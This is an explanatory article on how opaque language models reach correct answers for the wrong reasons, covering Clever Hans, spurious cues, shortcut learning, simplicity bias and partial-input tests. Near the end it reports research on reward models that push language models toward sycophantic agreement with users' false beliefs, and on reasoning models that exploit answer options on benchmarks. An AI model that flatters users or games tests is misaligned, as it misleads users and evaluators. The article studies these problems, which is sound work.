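# Opaque language models and correct answers reached for the wrong reasons

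## What an opaque language model is, and what it means to be right for the wrong reasons

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict or classify text. Large models have billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers can count how often a model's answers are correct, but they usually cannot tell what in the input led to a particular answer. Such a model is called opaque, or a black box. Opacity is a problem because a correct answer can be reached for the wrong reasons. A model may rely on a word that happened to accompany the right answer in its training data, or on a job applicant's sex, and still score as high on a test as a model that does the task properly.

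### Training and scoring

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer's software gives the network a passage with the next word missing, and the network assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. (Some models, such as Google's BERT, released in 2018, instead fill in words missing from the middle of a sentence.) A formula called the loss converts the probability p of the true word into a penalty, −log p, so a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of 0.05 gives a penalty of 3.0. An algorithm then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over a very large body of text.

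The developer then usually fine-tunes the model, which means continuing the training on a smaller set of examples suited to a particular task. Recent gains in capability come increasingly from refinement after the initial training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international scientific assessment. Most people use a finished model by prompting it, which changes no parameters. The user writes an instruction, perhaps with a few worked examples, and the model produces text that continues it.

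Much of the research on wrong reasons uses a task called natural language inference (NLI), which is deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) released 570,152 sentence pairs for this task in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. In one pair, the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" implies the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport", so the correct label is entailment. The other labels are contradiction and neutral. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) prints a premise from the same collection about a person on a horse jumping over a broken-down airplane. This premise contradicts the hypothesis that the person is in a diner ordering an omelette and is neutral on whether the person is training the horse for a competition.

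An evaluator scores a model on this task by counting how many of its labels match the correct ones. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, pointed out that most common measures likewise need only the predictions and the correct answers. Lipton inferred that people who also ask for an explanation must want something the score leaves out. The loss has the same limitation, since it too depends only on the output. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, add that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which of them training will find. These functions can disagree almost anywhere outside the training set.

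### Secrecy and complexity

Jenna Burrell, in *How the machine "thinks"* (2016), distinguished opacity caused by secrecy, by complexity, and by a lack of technical training among the people affected, which education can reduce. If a company keeps its parameters, code and training data secret, outsiders can study only inputs and outputs. A court or a regulator could end that secrecy by ordering disclosure, but the opacity caused by complexity would remain. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but the file contains billions of numbers with no indication of what any of them does. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, give complexity as the reason researchers generally treat large language models as black boxes.

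Lipton distinguishes several meanings of "transparency", the opposite of opacity. The strictest requires that a person could take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A model with one billion parameters needs roughly one multiplication per parameter for each word it produces, so a person doing one multiplication a second would need about 32 years per word. A weaker meaning requires each part of the model to have an intuitive meaning of its own. Even simple models can fall short of this. For example, in a formula that predicts flu, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the formula also includes old age or poor immunity. A third meaning requires understanding the training procedure well enough to prove what it will arrive at, which is possible for simple linear models but not for modern neural networks.

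Lipton concedes that humans have none of these kinds of transparency either. People explain their decisions afterwards, and some methods produce similar explanations for a model's answers. Such an explanation can be useful without describing how the answer came about.

### Clever Hans

A horse named Hans is the standard example of getting right answers for the wrong reasons. Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin, spent four years giving Hans lessons modelled on those of an elementary school. Hans then answered questions by tapping a hoof, and appeared to add, read, spell, keep the calendar and name musical notes. In September 1904 thirteen men, including a circus manager and a zoo director, signed a statement that they had watched closely and found no tricks, and they were right that there were none. Strangers could also get right answers from Hans when von Osten was away,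 which made fraud unlikely.

The psychologist Carl Stumpf, one of the thirteen, began a longer investigation that October, and his co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments. Pfungst describes them in *Clever Hans* (1911), the English version of a 1907 German book. At an ordinary exhibition the questioner nearly always knew the answer, so Pfungst alternated trials like that with trials in which nobody present knew it. Hans tapped the correct number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner had seen it on a card, but in 8% of 49 trials when nobody had. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 problems right this way, compared with 29 of 31 when the men repeated them knowing the answers.

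Tests with large blinders then showed that Hans relied on sight. He answered correctly in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner and in 2 of the 35 in which he could not. Pfungst eventually spotted the movements Hans was watching. After setting a problem, the questioner leaned forward very slightly to look at the hoof, and Hans began tapping. At the expected number, the questioner unknowingly jerked their head up very slightly, and Hans stopped.

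Pfungst then produced the signal deliberately, which is stronger evidence than the correlation alone. He asked Hans for 13 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. Twenty-six tests of this kind gave similar results.

Stumpf's report of December 1904 explained how the horse had learned to do this. Von Osten rewarded right answers with bread and carrots. The horse earned them by watching his teacher's posture, but counting would have earned them too, so the rewards could not favour either method as long as von Osten knew every answer. Watching was also quite dependable within its limits, and worked for several questioners, on many subjects, at distances of up to three and a half metres.

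### A test with one hundred items

The same thing can happen on a written test. Suppose an evaluator has 100 NLI pairs and asks of each only whether the hypothesis contradicts the premise. Suppose also that answering yes when the hypothesis contains "not", and no otherwise, gives the right answer for 90 of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other 10. One of those 10 might be "The man is not running", which contains "not" but follows from the premise "A man is asleep on a bench".

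One model answers "contradiction" whenever an item contains "not" and ignores everything else. Another compares the two sentences in each item and gets one item in ten wrong, regardless of the wording.

| | 90 items where cue and label agree | 10 items where they disagree | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that uses only the cue | 90 right | 0 right | 90% |
| Model that compares the sentences | 81 right | 9 right | 90% |

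Both models score 90%. On 90 of the 100 items, both methods lead to the same answer, so a correct answer there doesn't show which method a model used. The methods lead to different answers only on the other 10. A larger test from the same source would not help, because 10,000 items would split 9,000 to 1,000 and both models would again score 90%. But on a collection where "not" agrees with the label only half the time, the cue-only model would drop to 50% while the other stayed at 90%.

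Real models are seldom so consistent. One that got 6 of the 10 awkward items right might be using the cue some of the time, or it might have been unlucky, and ten items are too few to tell. Researchers therefore write many such items, as they did for the NLI test set HANS, whose name refers to the horse Clever Hans.

### Spurious cues and shortcuts

The word "not" in this example is a spurious cue, meaning a feature of the input that predicts the answer in the data at hand but isn't part of what makes the answer correct. Statisticians use "spurious" a little differently. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) defines a spurious correlation in their sense as one that arises by coincidence or from an outside variable that influences both sides. Such a correlation can still be reliable. In Bell and Wang's example, the phase of the moon drives both the tides and the brightness of the night.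 Neither affects the other, but a forecaster could still predict the tides reasonably well from the moonlight.

Machine-learning researchers rarely use "spurious" in its statistical sense. Bell and Wang examined 287 papers and found a causal definition in only 4% of them. The more common objections were that a correlation would not hold on new data (44%), that it was irrelevant to the task (36%), that relying on it would do harm (28%), and that a human would not use it (18%). A paper could raise several of these at once. "Spurious" can therefore express either a prediction about future errors or a judgement about what a model ought to use, and readers have to check which is meant.

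A decision rule that relies on a spurious cue is a shortcut. The term "shortcut learning" comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defined shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network classified new pictures with the same layout very well. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned the shapes' positions.

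At least three rules would have passed the original test: going by shape, going by position, or counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Geirhos and colleagues stress that nothing in the training pictures indicates that the people who set the task intended shape to be the rule. They therefore advise distinguishing performance on a dataset from the ability the dataset is supposed to measure. BERT, for example, beat chance on a test of understanding arguments partly by detecting the word "not", which doesn't require understanding the argument.

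### Two ways for a reason to be wrong

The reasons discussed so far are wrong because they fail in other cases, which is an epistemic fault, a fault in the reason as evidence. Geirhos and colleagues describe a model that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token that staff place in the picture, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate. It did much worse on scans from new hospitals.

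Sometimes the failure appears only once people act on the predictions. Lipton describes a model that assigned pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. Asthma patients in the records did survive more often, because doctors treated them more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, those patients would get less of the treatment that had kept them alive, and the pattern would no longer hold.

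A reason can also be wrong because nobody should use it, no matter how well it predicts. Lipton gives the example of an employer who wants to hire productive staff but must also act ethically and legally. Only productivity is easy to write into a formula. Lipton notes that a model's accuracy offers little assurance that it does not discriminate by race.

A stereotype can be a wrong reason because it is impermissible, because it will stop predicting, or both. Suppose a lender's records show that members of one ethnic group repay slightly less often, and that the difference is real and lasting. A model that lowers their scores becomes more accurate, but it also turns away a reliable borrower because of what other people did, which law and common morality forbid. If the difference instead arose because the lender used to charge that group higher interest, the stereotype is still impermissible,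 and it will also stop predicting repayment once the terms are equal.

Amazon's experimental hiring tool, which Geirhos and colleagues discuss as a shortcut, is a mixture of the two. It learned from past human decisions to rate men higher. Removing names from the résumés did not fix this, because the names of women's colleges still revealed the applicant's sex. Being male was poor evidence that someone would do the job well, but it may have been an excellent predictor of whom the company had chosen in the past, so using it would have improved the tool's score on a test that treated those choices as the correct answers.

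Opacity is therefore a harder problem when the fault is moral. A shortcut that fails elsewhere will eventually produce visible mistakes, though perhaps only after a system is in use, whereas a stereotype that keeps predicting well may never lower the score. An evaluator has to test for the stereotype directly, for instance by changing only an applicant's group and seeing whether the output changes. That requires someone to have thought of the trait beforehand. Madsen and colleagues note that fairness measures in general often need a finite list of protected attributes, and that any such list is likely to be incomplete.

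## Why training favours cues that merely correlate with the answer

The training loss depends only on a model's output, so if a cue and the intended rule give the same answer on every training example, nothing in training moves the model from the cue to the rule.

The cue can also have exceptions. In the hundred-item example, the word "not" led to the right label 90 times. A model that gave each answer a probability of 0.5 would have an average penalty of 0.69. A model that looked only for "not", and gave the answer it indicated a probability of 0.9, would average 0.33. Learning the cue therefore removes more than half of the penalty without comparing premise and hypothesis. Because of the ten exceptions, the intended rule would still do better, but it could lower the average penalty only by the remaining 0.33.

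### Models that tie on the test

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source that the developer kept out of training. They distinguish this from a fault in the data. In an example of faulty data, one skin-lesion classifier relied on the ink that surgeons had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. If the doctors knew things that the pictures didn't show, the most accurate model for those pictures had to use the ink. When a procedure is underspecified, a model without the shortcut would score just as well, but the developer may get one that uses it.

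The researchers measured how much this matters by pretraining BERT five times and changing only the random seed, which determines the parameters' starting values and other arbitrary choices. They then fine-tuned each version 20 times, which gave 100 models per task. One task was to score how similar two sentences are. They had each model compare "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking", and took the difference between the two scores. They repeated this for many professions and checked how closely the differences followed each profession's share of women in US labour statistics.

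All 100 models matched human similarity scores about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90, but their correlations with the labour statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, while the correlation with the labour statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

Accuracy correlated only weakly with reliance on gender (the rank correlation was 0.21 on the first task and 0.08 on the second), so a developer who kept the most accurate model would get a strong or a weak stereotype more or less by chance. A model can therefore do these tasks well without strong gender associations. Models from the same pretraining run tended to resemble each other, especially on pronouns, which suggests that pretraining had already determined part of the difference. Similarly, accuracy on natural language inference (NLI) stayed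 between 83.4% and 84.4% and had almost no relation to accuracy on HANS, a test set where a common shortcut fails.

### Why the simpler rule tends to win

Underspecification explains how training can produce a shortcut, but not why it should do so more often than chance. One explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient training (repeated small adjustments to the parameters) to find simple functions. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a classifier that distinguishes white swans from bears. Colour alone works for everything except polar bears, while shape works almost always but requires a more complicated function.

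The researchers measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight cuts needed to separate the classes. If all positive examples lie to the right of zero and all negative ones to the left, one cut is enough. If the classes alternate in five bands along a line, it takes four. They trained networks on artificial data with one single-cut feature and as many as 249 five-band features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. Scrambling all 249 complex features in the test data made no difference to the trained networks' accuracy, while scrambling the simple one reduced it to chance. The networks did learn the five-band features when the researchers left out the simple one.

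In another experiment, the simple feature could give only 95% accuracy, while each of the complex ones could give 100%. The networks still relied on the simple one and scored about 95%. Simplicity bias can therefore make networks favour a less predictive feature, which lowers accuracy even on data from the same source as the training data.

This happens partly because of how gradient training starts. When a single cut on a feature separates the classes, every example shifts the feature's weight in the same direction. When the classes form bands, examples of one class lie on both sides of the other, so their effects largely cancel at first. By the time a network could learn the bands, the simple feature has already removed most of the loss, and the remaining adjustments are small. Shah and colleagues proved a related result, that training a small network on data with one simple feature and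 one three-band feature gives almost all the weight to the simple one.

How far this carries over to language is less certain. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that the early demonstrations used partly synthetic data because the field had no general definition of a feature. Shah and colleagues hypothesise that spurious cues in real data are simple. This is plausible for the word "not", since spotting a word takes far less computation than comparing two sentences. But a pretrained language model has already learned a great deal before fine-tuning, so a rule that is complicated for an untrained network may be simple for it.

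### Single words as evidence

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argued in *Competency Problems* that for a language dataset to leave no simple cues, no single word should predict the label by itself. "Amazing" usually appears in favourable film reviews, but it can follow a negation or be sarcastic, so a competent reader reads the rest. Gardner and colleagues call a task a competency problem if every word, taken alone, leaves all labels equally likely.

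Datasets are biased because people produce them. Gardner and colleagues model this bias by imagining a person who draws examples from an unbiased pool and discards some that seem odd. If the person discards a negative review containing "amazing" with probability r, positive reviews make up 1/(2 − r) of the remaining reviews with that word. This share is 50% when r = 0 and 67% when r = 0.5. The researchers don't suggest that anyone works this way, only that the results resemble biased data.

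The number of reviews does not appear in that formula, so collecting more of them in the same way leaves the bias where it was. It does make the bias easier to detect. The test statistic is

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where p is the share of a word's occurrences that carry a given label, p₀ is the share expected without bias, and n is the number of occurrences. NLI has three labels, so p₀ = 1/3. Suppose a word carries the label "contradiction" 60% of the time. If it occurs 20 times, z is about 2.5, and if it occurs 400 times, z is about 11.3.

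Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words at once, so they set a strict threshold, a z of about 5, to avoid false alarms. The word in the example would cross it after about 80 occurrences. A word that occurs 10,000 times would cross it with a share of just under 36%. A high z means that a correlation is unlikely to be a coincidence, but it does not measure the correlation's strength. Whether the correlation is a coincidence still matters for a learner, because a pattern in 20 examples may be noise that fails on the next 20, while a pattern in 400 will probably lower the loss on held-out examples too.

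In the NLI collection of Bowman and colleagues, the words over the threshold included ordinary ones such as "for" and "to", which were associated with the neutral label, and "there" and "near", which were associated with entailment. To test whether a model had learned these associations, Gardner and colleagues gave it single words without any other text. The model's probability for a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for words with the highest z for that label than for words with the lowest. On a dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference was 2 points. This fits the argument about quantity, but the two datasets were tested with different models, and a model may treat a lone word differently from the same word in a sentence.

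Hiring more annotators helps only if their biases differ. Personal habits of phrasing cancel out across a large group, but a prejudice that most of the group shares does not.

Changing one word of a sentence often reverses the correct label, but a dataset rarely contains both versions. A function that ignores some of these changes can therefore fit the data. Gradient training tends to favour such functions, which is an example of simplicity bias.

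### Which correlations count as spurious

Under this definition, nearly every correlation between a word and a label is spurious. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this groups very different correlations together. If the reviewers in a dataset like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" in "the pizza was amazing" will correlate with positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the verdict, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. The correlation with "pizza" is also the one likely to fail in other datasets, because other reviewers may well dislike pizza, while hardly anyone uses "amazing" as criticism.

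Eisenstein also shows that a word can matter without being informative. If half of all positive reviews and half of all negative ones contain a negation, as in "isn't disappointing" and "isn't delicious", then neither "isn't" nor "delicious" predicts the verdict by itself, yet changing either one reverses it. Such perfect balance is very rare, so single words will almost always correlate with labels, and identifying the correlations that could make a model unreliable requires knowledge of the task. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (Gui and Ji, 2025) cites a similar theoretical result that spurious factors can't be distinguished from causal ones using the data alone, without outside information.

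*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) uses two probabilities to describe how a good model should treat a cue. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature did. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, and a model should ignore it. "Not" in an NLI item often scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency. A reader can't tell whether "The differential will ___ grow" contradicts its premise without knowing whether the gap holds a "not". A model therefore has to use the word, and goes wrong only if it ignores the rest of the input.

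In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) doubt that balancing the data can remove such correlations. In their smallest example, the training phrases "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, as Gardner and colleagues would want. A model can still memorise the pairs, and will then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing pairs of words as well would leave longer phrases as cues, and balancing every combination would leave the model nothing to learn.

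They also question whether full balance is desirable. People are usually happy to receive a gift. This is only a correlation, since some gifts disappoint, but a reader who didn't assume it would misunderstand much ordinary text.

The basic prediction still holds despite these objections. Gardner and colleagues are right that ordinary datasets are full of single-word cues and that more data of the same kind will not remove them. But counting correlations overstates the problem, because a sound model would use many of the same words. A model goes wrong when it relies on a cue alone or uses one that has no bearing on the answer.

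### Stereotypes in training text

Models learn stereotypes in pretraining through the same arithmetic. Suppose that in some collection of text, "she" follows the words "the nurse said that" nine times out of ten and "he" follows them once. Giving "she" a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5 then lowers the average penalty by as much as the cue "not" did. That probability is correct for the text, but the correlation behind it becomes a wrong reason when someone uses the model to assess a particular nurse.

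In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) planted associations of this kind in training data. They invented 20,000 people, each with a birth city, a university, an employer and other details, and wrote training texts about half of them. A person's surname determined a detail with a probability the researchers chose, and otherwise the detail was random. The link resembled the way a surname ending in "-kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. The researchers also trained the models to reply "I don't know" about people who weren't in the texts. The stronger the link with surnames, the less often the models gave this reply when they should have, and the less accurately they recalled details about people who were in the texts. Models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million.

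The researchers then asked GPT-5 and other large models factual questions. Answers were more confident and more consistent when the names in the question and the answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles, even when the answer was wrong. Shared articles are a rough measure of mere correlation, since names may also appear together because they are really connected.

Wang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, any model of a certain class that generalises well must also pick up such correlations. A model that only memorised its examples would avoid them, but would be useless on new inputs. If the result holds more widely, stereotyping is partly a by-product of the ability to generalise, which makes language models useful.

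Data with equal numbers from each group may not prevent unequal treatment. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that a model can do worse on one group because that group's examples are more complex for it, even when there is no obvious shortcut.

### Cues in reward models

Many developers add a further stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model has learned a shortcut, the language model's training will favour answers that fit that shortcut.

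Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested for shortcuts by rewriting answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, heavier in jargon or more like a list, while changing as little else as possible. The preferences of reward models and of language models acting as judges conflicted with those of most human raters in 39% of cases. The five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with human preference and +0.36 with the reward models' preference.

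The training data are a likely source of these preferences. When only one of two answers contained a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time; when only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Lists are a weak example of a shortcut, because human raters mostly liked them in the rewritten answers too. With jargon, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time, although annotators had favoured it only slightly in the training data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that part of the correlation between length and reward is legitimate, since a longer answer may contain more information.

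*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives how a reward model's scores change a language model's answers. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. In the idealised form of RLHF, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief half the time and corrects the user the other half, and agreeing earns one more unit of reward. After training with β = 1 it will agree 73% of the time, and with β = 2, 88%. A model that never agreed before training still would not, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero.

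To see how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question in a set where the user suggested something false. The agreeing answers earned the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers to choose from grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the rest.

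### From the data to a particular model

The theory gives good reason to expect shortcuts in models trained on ordinary text, but it can't establish that a given model uses a given cue. The hundred BERT models differed widely in how much they relied on gender, even though they shared their design, data and training procedure.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) also finds that models of different designs can rely on different cues. In a large NLI dataset, the odds of contradiction are 2.86 times as high when "never" is present, but a model trained on that dataset may or may not rely on the word. The paper's software searches the data for patterns correlated with a label, rewrites examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct answer, and checks whether the model's probability for that label falls. These tests confirmed that BERT relied on nine of ten patterns, and that RoBERTa,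 a later model of similar design trained on the same examples, relied on six. RoBERTa was unaffected by cues for contradiction that BERT relied on. On sentiment classification, the software again found patterns correlated with the labels, but found no sign that the model used any of them.

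## Tests that withhold part of the input

A partial-input test checks whether a dataset allows a shortcut by hiding part of the input that the task should require and measuring how often a model still answers correctly. In NLI, for example, the hypothesis alone should not reveal the label. Always giving the most common label is correct about a third of the time when the three labels are equally frequent. A classifier that does much better than this without the premise must have found cues to the label in the hypotheses.

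### Hypotheses without premises

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran this test on ten NLI datasets. For each dataset, they trained a neural network on the hypotheses and labels, without the premises, and tested it on new hypotheses. On six of the ten, the network did better than always guessing the most common label. On SNLI, which Bowman and colleagues released, it scored 69%, compared with 34% for that guess. On one dataset that researchers had generated from older annotations, it scored 87%, while the best published model given both sentences had scored 81%. On the other four datasets, it did no better than guessing the most common label. All four were small, with about 10,000 pairs or fewer, so they may have contained no cues, or too few examples for the network to learn them.

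Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues got similar results in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) with a simpler classifier that used only words and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67% of SNLI correctly, and about 53% of MultiNLI, a later collection with more varied texts.

"Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data" traces the cues to the way crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw a premise and had to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. A quick way to write a true sentence is to make the premise more general, so "animal" and "outdoors" became signs of entailment. For a sentence that might be true, workers often added a reason or a purpose. For a false one, they used a negation or wrote that somebody was sleeping when the premise described an activity. "Cat"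 also indicated contradiction, probably because many of the photo captions used as premises were about dogs. The instructions may have encouraged these patterns, since their sample premise was about two dogs running through a field and the sample answers included "There are animals outdoors" and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick".

Hypotheses written by language models contain similar clues to the label. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers given no premises did well on three datasets of such hypotheses. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses did much better on other language models' hypotheses than on the human-written ones in SNLI, which suggests that the models share patterns of phrasing.

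### BERT and the argument test

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) studied a task on which BERT had come surprisingly close to human performance. Each item gives a claim, a reason for it and two possible warrants, which are unstated assumptions connecting the reason to the claim. The model must choose the warrant that supports the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

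BERT's best run scored 77%, while people without training averaged 80%. But in 64% of the items, the word "not" appeared in only one of the two warrants, and that warrant was correct in 61% of those items. Other common words were weaker cues. When Niven and Kao trained BERT on the warrants alone, its best run still scored 71%. Adding the reasons raised this to 75%, and adding the claims instead raised it to 73%. Niven and Kao added these gains of four and two points to the 71% and concluded that cues explained the whole 77%. That sum is unreliable because it uses only the best runs. Adding either the reasons or the claims lowered BERT's median score.

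Niven and Kao's second experiment is much stronger evidence. They added a copy of each item with the claim negated and the correct answer switched. For example, the warrant that all other search engines redirect to Google is correct if the claim is that Google is a harmful monopoly, and wrong if the claim is that it isn't. Every warrant is right once and wrong once, so its wording alone can't indicate whether it is correct. BERT, trained on the original items, averaged 50% on this balanced set, which is chance, and its best run reached 53%. Niven and Kao concluded that it had learned nothing about understanding arguments. BERT received the complete items in this experiment, so the result is evidence about BERT itself, at least when trained on the roughly 1,200 examples available for this task.

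### Whether a model with the whole input uses it

Hypothesis-only scores are less direct evidence, because they come from a classifier trained only on hypotheses. A model trained on both premises and hypotheses may have learned something else.

Gururangan and colleagues tried to close this gap by calling test items easy if their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled them correctly and hard if it had not. They then tested three leading NLI models that used both sentences. The best scored 93% on the easy SNLI items and 73% on the hard ones, and they concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues. The drop gives this some support, but a model that used only the classifier's cues would have got every hard item wrong, and all three models got at least 69% of them right.

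Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare training a model to teaching a person with examples that contain giveaways. A person who never sees the premises has to use the giveaways, but one who sees the full examples may still learn to do the task properly. To test whether models had learned the task or relied on giveaways, Srikanth and Rudinger chose items that a model could label from partial information or simple word patterns, and rewrote the context so that the correct label changed. For example, the hypothesis that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert contradicted the original premise, which put her in a green field, so they wrote a new premise that put her in the Sahara.

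RoBERTa, trained on the original data, got roughly three quarters of the 600 rewritten items right. A simple classifier based on words and short phrases got 16% of the SNLI items right and 24% of the rest, which came from a related task. RoBERTa got only 42% right when the rewrite changed a neutral item to an entailment, but overall it was clearly using the premise.

Later work found that whether models ignore the premise depends on the dataset. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replaced each premise with one from another example rather than deleting it, because a model used to pairs of sentences may behave oddly when it gets only one. Two unrelated sentences are nearly always neutral, so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should change its answer. Models trained on RTE, a small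 NLI dataset, did so at least 97% of the time. On MultiNLI, the figure ranged from 47% to 82%, so even the best model kept nearly a fifth of those answers after the premise had become irrelevant.

On reading-comprehension data, models trained on half of the input did very well, yet models trained on all of it nearly always changed their answers when half of it changed. Accuracy didn't predict how often a model changed its answers either. Adding worked examples to the prompt made GPT-3 more accurate on the standard test, but on MultiNLI the share of answers it changed fell from 93% to 62%. A model that changes most of its answers may still be using a shortcut. One that only checked whether the two sentences had words in common would pass, since unrelated sentences have few.

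A high partial-input score therefore shows that a dataset's answers can be predicted without doing the task, but it is only a reason to look further into a model trained on the whole input.

### Answer options without the question

Developers now often compare models on multiple-choice exams. The equivalent test for these exams hides the question and shows only the answer options. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) reports results from this test for 12 language models, using 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (college subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate subjects). Every model scored above chance. GPT-5 chose the right option for 55.7% of the ARC items, compared with about 25% for guessing.

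The researchers also compared answers given immediately with answers given after written reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when models saw only the options, and in at least 25 when they also saw the question. Longer reasoning added little to options-only accuracy. On Super GPQA, a few models that answered immediately, including GPT-5 Mini, scored nearly as well without the question as with it, so the options could account for most of their score. When these models reasoned first, they scored clearly higher with the question than without it.

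In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks. Given only the answer options, the weakest reasoning model (one trained to reason before answering) did better than the strongest model without such training. Part of this advantage depended on the correct answer being among the options. When the researchers replaced the right answer with "no other option is correct" in some items, and a wrong answer with it in the rest, the reasoning models' lead shrank from 12.6 points to 5.3. Using more difficult wrong answers helped less reliably. Nearly all models still beat chance without the questions on MMLU-Pro, a revision of MMLU with ten options per question instead of four.

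Benchmarks for models that accept images have the same weakness. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six such benchmarks and found that four leading models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average. This ratio is not corrected for guessing. On four-option questions, a model that scored 80% with the images would keep 31% of its accuracy by choosing at random.

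In another experiment, which avoids that problem, they trained a small language model that cannot process images on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outscored every leading image model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The wording of such a test also matters. GPT-5.1 did worse when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they asked the question as though the image were there. An evaluator who only asks for guesses may underestimate how well a model can answer from the text alone.

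### Questions without the options

A model that can choose correctly from the options alone may still ignore these cues when it has the question. Raman and colleagues therefore also gave models each question with and without its options. They define exploitation as

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

where A_MC is the accuracy with k options and A_FT is the accuracy when the model must write its own answer. The formula allows for lucky guesses. Suppose a model scores 90% with four options and 60% without them. Guessing on the 40% it could not answer would have brought it to 70%, so E is 20 percentage points.

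Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the answer options before reasoning, and guessing did not explain the difference. On about 23% of the questions that reasoning models got right only with the options, the model calculated an answer that was slightly off and then chose the nearest option.

Newer models show a similar drop. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 12 models on questions from three medical exam datasets, and average accuracy fell from 82.3% with the answer options to 50.9% without them. The two models specialised in medicine lost the most, 38 and 40 points. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), which tested chatbots on the news, the average gap was 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 21 for the much weaker GPT-4o mini.

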